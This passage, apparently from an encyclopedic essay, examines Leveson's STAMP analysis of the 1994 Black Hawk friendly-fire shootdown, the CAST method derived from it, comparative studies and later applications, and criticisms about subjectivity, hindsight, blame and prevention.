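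Coordination had been weakening for years. In September 1991 the task force gained aircraft and lost many of its ground troops. The person responsible for communication between the Army coordination centre and the air component left, and nobody took over the job, though some contact evidently continued. Staff began to revise the operations plan, but investigators found no evidence that they finished. The last staff member who seems to have actively coordinated helicopter flights with the air component left in January 1994, and the helicopter unit had sent nobody to the weekly scheduling meetings since December 1993. A new Army liaison officer arrived in April but did not yet fully understand how the two commands worked together.

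The board found that most of the important people in the air component and on the task force staff did not think coordinating the helicopters was their job. A hearing officer recommended no action against the task force's chief of staff, who was new, had followed his commander's priorities and had relied on experienced colonels. Leveson comments that this leaves the impression that nobody was in charge and everyone thought someone else was.

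### Orders that did not match

The Army and the Air Force also worked from different versions of the daily tasking order. About two years before the shootdown, someone on the air component's staff decided that aircraft should change to a second Mode I code inside the no-fly zone. According to Snook, nobody could remember exactly how or why. Messengers took a printed order with the new instruction to the units at Incirlik. The Army helicopter unit, at Diyarbakir in Turkey, received an electronic version that lacked the instruction but was otherwise identical.

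The helicopter pilots were therefore using the code in the orders they had, so they were not careless. But GAO had found that the wrong code should not have kept the F-15s from getting a reply.

The radio frequency was the result of another decision. The task force commander testified that his staff had presented using the enroute frequency as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked compatible HAVE QUICK radios. Presumably the staff wanted to make sure that the AWACS could hear the helicopters. But nobody told the people who wrote the F-15 pilots' procedures, and the Black Hawk stayed off the list of aircraft that required ordinary radio mode. Leveson points out that only Piper reports this testimony, which the board's report, GAO and Snook all leave out.

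Army helicopters flying to Zakhu were officially exempt from the rule that fighters went first. A policy letter narrowed this exemption in September 1993. The sentence Leveson quotes from the letter required AWACS coverage for helicopters leaving the security zone, and the Black Hawk pilots thought they had it. Her own summary adds a requirement for fighter coverage, which they did not have when they set off for Irbil, so whether they broke the rule depends on which version is right.

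### The commander's false assurance

The task force commander believed, from his own flying, that the AWACS crews were tracking the helicopters and that all the fighter squadrons had the helicopters' schedules. He had ridden in the Black Hawks dozens of times and heard their pilots report positions to the AWACS by code name, and nothing in the replies suggested that the controllers were not using the code names. He was also an active F-16 pilot who saw the helicopter schedules at F-16 briefings, and he assumed that the F-15 pilots received them too.

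He had correctly observed the F-16 squadron's practice, but the whole force did not share it. Leveson and colleagues had argued in 2002 that he formed such impressions because the operation had no formal auditing. His evidence also needs some caution because he received a letter of admonition and lost his command, which gave him an interest in showing that the AWACS crews had misled him.

He was well informed about another problem, the F-15 pilots' discipline. He testified that he had regularly sent people home for breaking rules, and that most of them were F-15 pilots. Close calls had led to a safety meeting about a week before the shootdown. He had also asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot to join his staff, but the commander of the 17th Air Force told him that none could be spared. In 2011 Leveson named a lack of awareness at the highest levels of command as a key factor.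 That fits the missing schedules much better than it fits F-15 discipline, because the warning about discipline went up the chain of command and a senior officer turned down the request for help.

### No root cause

Leveson uses the helicopters' radio frequency to show why she thinks the shootdown had no "root cause". The helicopter pilots seem partly to blame if an investigator traces events back only as far as their failure to change frequency. Going back further, to the decision to keep them on the enroute frequency, shows that they were following orders. She sees no better basis for separating "direct" causes from "contributory" ones.

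The choice of label can lead to deaths. In 1972 a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilot landed safely. The manufacturer blamed a baggage handler and did not correct the underlying design. Two years later a cargo door opened on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

Leveson criticises Secretary of Defense William Perry's summary of the shootdown, which listed four errors and failures: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew did not intervene, the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations, and the IFF systems failed. She objects that reducing the accident to four causes makes it harder to learn from. Perry's list includes an organisational failure but does not explain it.

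Her argument shows that there is no neutral way to pick one event as the root cause. It does not show that every cause is equally important, although later in the book she writes that "no part is more important than another". She does not keep to this herself, since she calls the split between the air component and the Army coordination centre a major contributor and accepts that investigators may have to choose the recommendations that would prevent the most accidents. She specifically rejects ranking causes by blame, and concedes that STAMP will therefore probably be of little use in lawsuits.

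### What changed afterwards

The military fixed many of the problems that Leveson later described. The table lists her findings next to the changes that she, her 2002 co-authors and the GAO reported.

| Problem | Change after the shootdown |
|---|---|
| Helicopters and fighters could not talk | New radios for the Black Hawks; until these were ready, fighters had to stay on frequencies the helicopters could use |
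| Helicopters used a different frequency and IFF code | Helicopter pilots had to monitor the no-fly zone's frequency and use its code |
| F-15 pilots did not know the helicopters' schedule | Helicopter flight times went into the daily tasking order, and crews had to keep to them |
| AWACS crews lost track of helicopters | Radio contact at least every twenty minutes in flight, broadcasts of helicopter positions, and retraining for every crew |
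| AWACS crews were overworked | Temporary duty fell from 166 to 135 days a year, against a target of 120 |
| Pilots could not recognise Black Hawks | White strips on the rotor blades and new recognition training |
| The ACE waited for pilots to consult him | Clearer roles, but no other change |
| The task force staff had no F-15 pilot | One joined |

GAO reported that commanders made some of these changes within 24 hours: they changed the rules of engagement, added the helicopter times to the tasking order and defined the AWACS crews' duties more closely. They could see without STAMP that the two services had failed to coordinate.

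Most of the changes, however, gave pilots and AWACS crews more rules to follow. Leveson wanted commanders to check whether everyday practice still matched the rules, but she reports no specific change that did this. There may have been one, since the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a review in July 1994 that was meant to strengthen oversight of joint task forces. Without such checks, practice could have drifted from the new rules as it had from the old ones. Helicopter crews now had to keep strictly to published routes and times, but the Army had kept its plans vague because its missions changed every day. If missions still changed that often, the crews had the same reason as before to work around the schedule.

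## Tests, criticism and later use of the analysis, 2011 to 2026

Leveson's chapter on the shootdown gave an example of a full STAMP analysis but no procedure for other investigators to follow. She set out a procedure later in the same book and called it CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP).

### From the shootdown to CAST

CAST has nine steps, and an investigator need not finish one before starting the next:

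1. Identify the system and the hazard involved in the loss.
2. Identify the safety constraints that go with that hazard.
3. Draw the safety control structure, with each controller's responsibilities, controls and feedback.
4. List the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Work out why the physical controls did not prevent it.
6. Move up the hierarchy and explain how and why each level allowed inadequate control below it.
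7. Examine coordination and communication across the whole structure.
8. Look for changes that weakened the structure over time.
9. Make recommendations.

The first six steps of CAST closely follow the shootdown analysis. In that analysis, Leveson mostly discussed poor coordination and gradual change level by level, whereas CAST requires the investigator to look for each of them separately.

Wong's STAMP analysis of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what the seventh step can reveal. Wong drew all the links through which the air traffic controller in Zurich could in theory have communicated with others, then those that still worked that night. Maintenance had put the direct telephone line out of use and the backup failed, so a neighbouring centre that saw the collision coming could not get through. A second controller was in the break room. The only complete link left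 was between the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which could advise the pilots but not steer the planes.

The other addition is a step for making recommendations. The military had already made its changes by the time Leveson wrote about the shootdown, so she demonstrated this step on a fictional chemical plant accident. Rainwater gets into a storage tank, and the resulting toxic cloud kills more than four hundred people. Her recommendations range from keeping rain out of the tanks to holding emergency drills for the town. She admits that many are simply good safety management, which suggests that a competent investigator could have reached them without CAST.

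Leveson published a *CAST Handbook* in 2019. According to Joel Parker Henderson's summary, *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, it divides the work into five parts and adds a checklist of factors that affect the whole structure, including safety culture, economics and how an organisation stores and shares information about hazards. Investigators also keep a running list of unanswered questions. The AWACS manual's two-minute position log, which Leveson could not confirm in 2011, would belong on that list.

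### Tests against other methods

The 2011 book reports three comparisons, all by graduate students. Arnold, at Lund University in Sweden, analysed one air traffic incident with both STAMP and SOAM (Systemic Occurrence Analysis Methodology), the method used by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. He found SOAM useful for guiding the investigator and communicating results. It directed the investigator to the context of the events, the failed barriers and the organisational factors, but not to the processes that had produced them. STAMP covered the upper levels of control and how the system had changed in more depth.

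Nelson, also at Lund, analyzed the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191, in which the pilots took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. He concluded that the official investigators had defined the causes narrowly and recommended nothing that would correct the underlying control structure.

Stringfellow, at MIT, studied the crash of an unmanned Predator-B aircraft near Nogales, Arizona. Other analysts had already examined it with HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System), a list of categories of human and organisational error. Stringfellow used STAMP with extra prompts about human and organisational error. She found everything in the HFACS analysis and more, including problems in how the Federal Aviation Administration had approved the aircraft's flights. She objected that many of the HFACS categories were "just another label for human error in disguise".

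Three things weaken these comparisons. Nelson and Stringfellow worked on accidents that others had already investigated, so they could start from the published findings and add to them. A longer list of factors is also not necessarily better. Finally, the researchers had connections to Leveson. Stringfellow helped with the book's CAST chapter, and MIT's list of STAMP publications says both Lund theses were supervised by Sidney Dekker, who later wrote several papers with Leveson.

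In *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012) applied four methods to the shootdown and judged them on eleven criteria. EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), which maps a team's tasks, communications and information as networks, appeared to perform best. The other three were STAMP, HFACS and AcciMap. Rasmussen developed AcciMap, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018) describes as a way to identify failures at every level, from government policy down to equipment, and link them by cause and effect.

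Stanton had helped to develop EAST, so this comparison should be read with the same caution as those by Leveson's associates. The ranking also depends on the criteria, and a method designed to analyse teamwork has an advantage on an accident in which teams failed to talk to each other. The ranking doesn't show that Leveson got the causes wrong.

Two people who use CAST on the same accident may also disagree. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the method at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Groups of two to five staff analyzed two real events with an expert's help and then compared their results with the official reports. Most of their findings, including mistaken engineering assumptions and the reasons for unsafe behaviour, were missing from those reports. Groups of about four or more produced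 the most consistent results.

That is encouraging, but after each step the expert reviewed every group's results with all the groups, so seeing one another's results could have led them to agree. No group used a conventional method under the same conditions. All the participants thought the agency would benefit from CAST, though about a third of them had missed sessions. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people could not become proficient from reading alone and needed supervised practice.

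### Later accidents

McCarthy (2013) applied CAST to a second friendly-fire case in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. On 22 March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery received no reply to its IFF query, and its crew fired in self-defence. British investigators presumed that the aircraft's IFF equipment was faulty.

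In both accidents the shooters got no lasting friendly reply from IFF. The two pilots over Iraq in 1994 misidentified what they saw, whereas the Patriot crew acted on a computer's classification. McCarthy could treat the computer as another controller with a wrong process model. He spends about three pages on the physical level and seventeen on the levels above it, and finds several areas of inadequate control.

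The thesis shows that CAST can handle a case with much more automation. It is poor evidence that a conventional inquiry would have missed the organisational causes, because the British inquiry had already examined the Patriot's classification criteria, crew training, the rules of engagement and the routing of aircraft. McCarthy also chose STAMP in advance because he believed it suited complex systems better, and Leveson supervised him.

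Analysts have since applied CAST to much more than aircraft accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists CAST investigations of the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used it to analyze an incident at an industrial partner's plant. In 2025 Braden Brower, an MIT student, applied it to suicides and substance abuse among sailors during the overhaul of the aircraft carrier USS George Washington.

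That year, Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas analyzed a hypothetical accident based on a real incident involving a Sikorsky S92A helicopter. The S92A is not certified for raised offshore landing decks but flies to them under FAA exemptions. They found unsafe decisions by crews, operators, the manufacturer and the FAA.

Researchers have also begun to apply CAST to artificial intelligence. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) sorted 100 incidents into seven kinds of loss and fourteen hazards, then analyzed one case in detail. A health system had used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it on insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were, and the Black patients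 it enrolled were much sicker than the white ones. Walsh and Schulker found that doctors, administrators and engineers had no feedback on how the algorithm performed in use. They also warned that returning decisions to doctors would help only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias. Their paper does not use the shootdown as an example.

### Is the choice of constraints any less subjective?

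An analyst using STAMP still has to decide which constraints to write down and how far up the hierarchy to go, although Leveson wrote in 2004 that safety engineers needed a "less subjective" understanding of accidents. She criticised investigators for stopping at a convenient event, but her own detailed analysis of the shootdown stops at the task force commander. Somebody above him presumably decided how soon each service got new radios. Her constraint for the Joint Chiefs is even looser. If their guidelines must prevent friendly fire in any situation, every friendly-fire accident violates the constraint.

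Her best reply is that investigators can take many constraints from outside the analysis. Laws and industry standards set out which controls a system should have had, and she argues that comparing the system with them makes the analysis "less arbitrary". Air Force regulations provided such a standard in the disagreement over which unknown aircraft the AWACS surveillance section had to track. This works best at the lower levels, which have many written rules, and helps much less with the Joint Chiefs.

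### Hindsight

A control that did not prevent an accident looks inadequate afterwards, regardless of what anyone could have known beforehand. Leveson treats words such as "should have" and "could have" in accident reports as signs of hindsight bias. She shows how to avoid this bias using a real case in which a chemical tank overflowed and injured several workers.

The official report said that the control room operator should have known from the evidence that the tank was filling. Leveson reconstructs what he knew. His panel showed the valve as closed, but it displayed only the command he had sent, not the valve's position. The flow meter showed no flow, and a colleague at the tank had seen none either. He did not know that one level alarm was broken. The other sounded, but it gave a false alarm about once a month. Stored data would have revealed the flow, but he had no reason to call it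 up and was dealing with an alarm elsewhere in the plant.

This is a good defence of the operator, but it helps less in judging the equipment and the organisation, because investigators did not ask why the valve had no position sensor until the tank had overflowed. The charge of inadequate control is strongest where somebody gave a warning in advance, as the Black Hawk pilots did when they complained about radar lock-ons. The task force commander, however, had no warning that AWACS crews were ignoring the helicopters' code names.

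### Does the model excuse individuals?

Joan Piper did not accept that nobody was to blame for her daughter's death, and an analysis that finds causes throughout a hierarchy can look like an excuse. A similar argument arose in medicine in 2014, when the physician Philip Levitt challenged the systems approach to medical accidents in a letter to *BMJ Quality & Safety* and asked why rates of harm to patients were not improving. Dekker and Leveson replied in "The Bad Apple Theory Won't Work".

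Leveson argues that blame makes people hide what investigators need to know, and that it tends to fall on those with the least power or those closest to the accident. She concedes that this does not help a court. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what autonomous AI agents do, points out that CAST is used to find out why and how an accident happened, but liability and insurance also require an account of who was responsible and to what extent.

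Leveson gives a better answer elsewhere in the book: managers should hold people accountable for ignoring required safety checks "even when no accident results". By that standard, the F-15 pilots who at first ignored the ACE a week before the shootdown were already accountable to their commanders, regardless of the 26 deaths that followed.

### Can it prevent accidents?

Even a good explanation of one past accident cannot show that the model prevents future ones. Leveson has in effect accepted prevention as the test. In slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, she says the question is whether event-chain models give the most useful explanation for preventing accidents, not whether they are right or wrong. Blane and colleagues likewise called for research into which methods work before an accident as well as after one.

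The best evidence so far concerns STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in advance that Leveson also built on STAMP. In 2022 Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas reported a blind test. Two qualified teams examined the same industrial system, one with STPA and the other with HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), the standard method in the process industry. Neither team knew that flaws in the system had already caused a costly incident. According to MIT's summary, the STPA team made recommendations that would have prevented the incident and that the HAZOP team missed.

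This is a much fairer design than comparing a new analysis with an old report. But the study covered one system, tested STPA rather than CAST, and included a researcher who had helped to develop STPA. Neither this study nor the comparisons of CAST measured whether accidents became rarer in organisations that adopted the methods.
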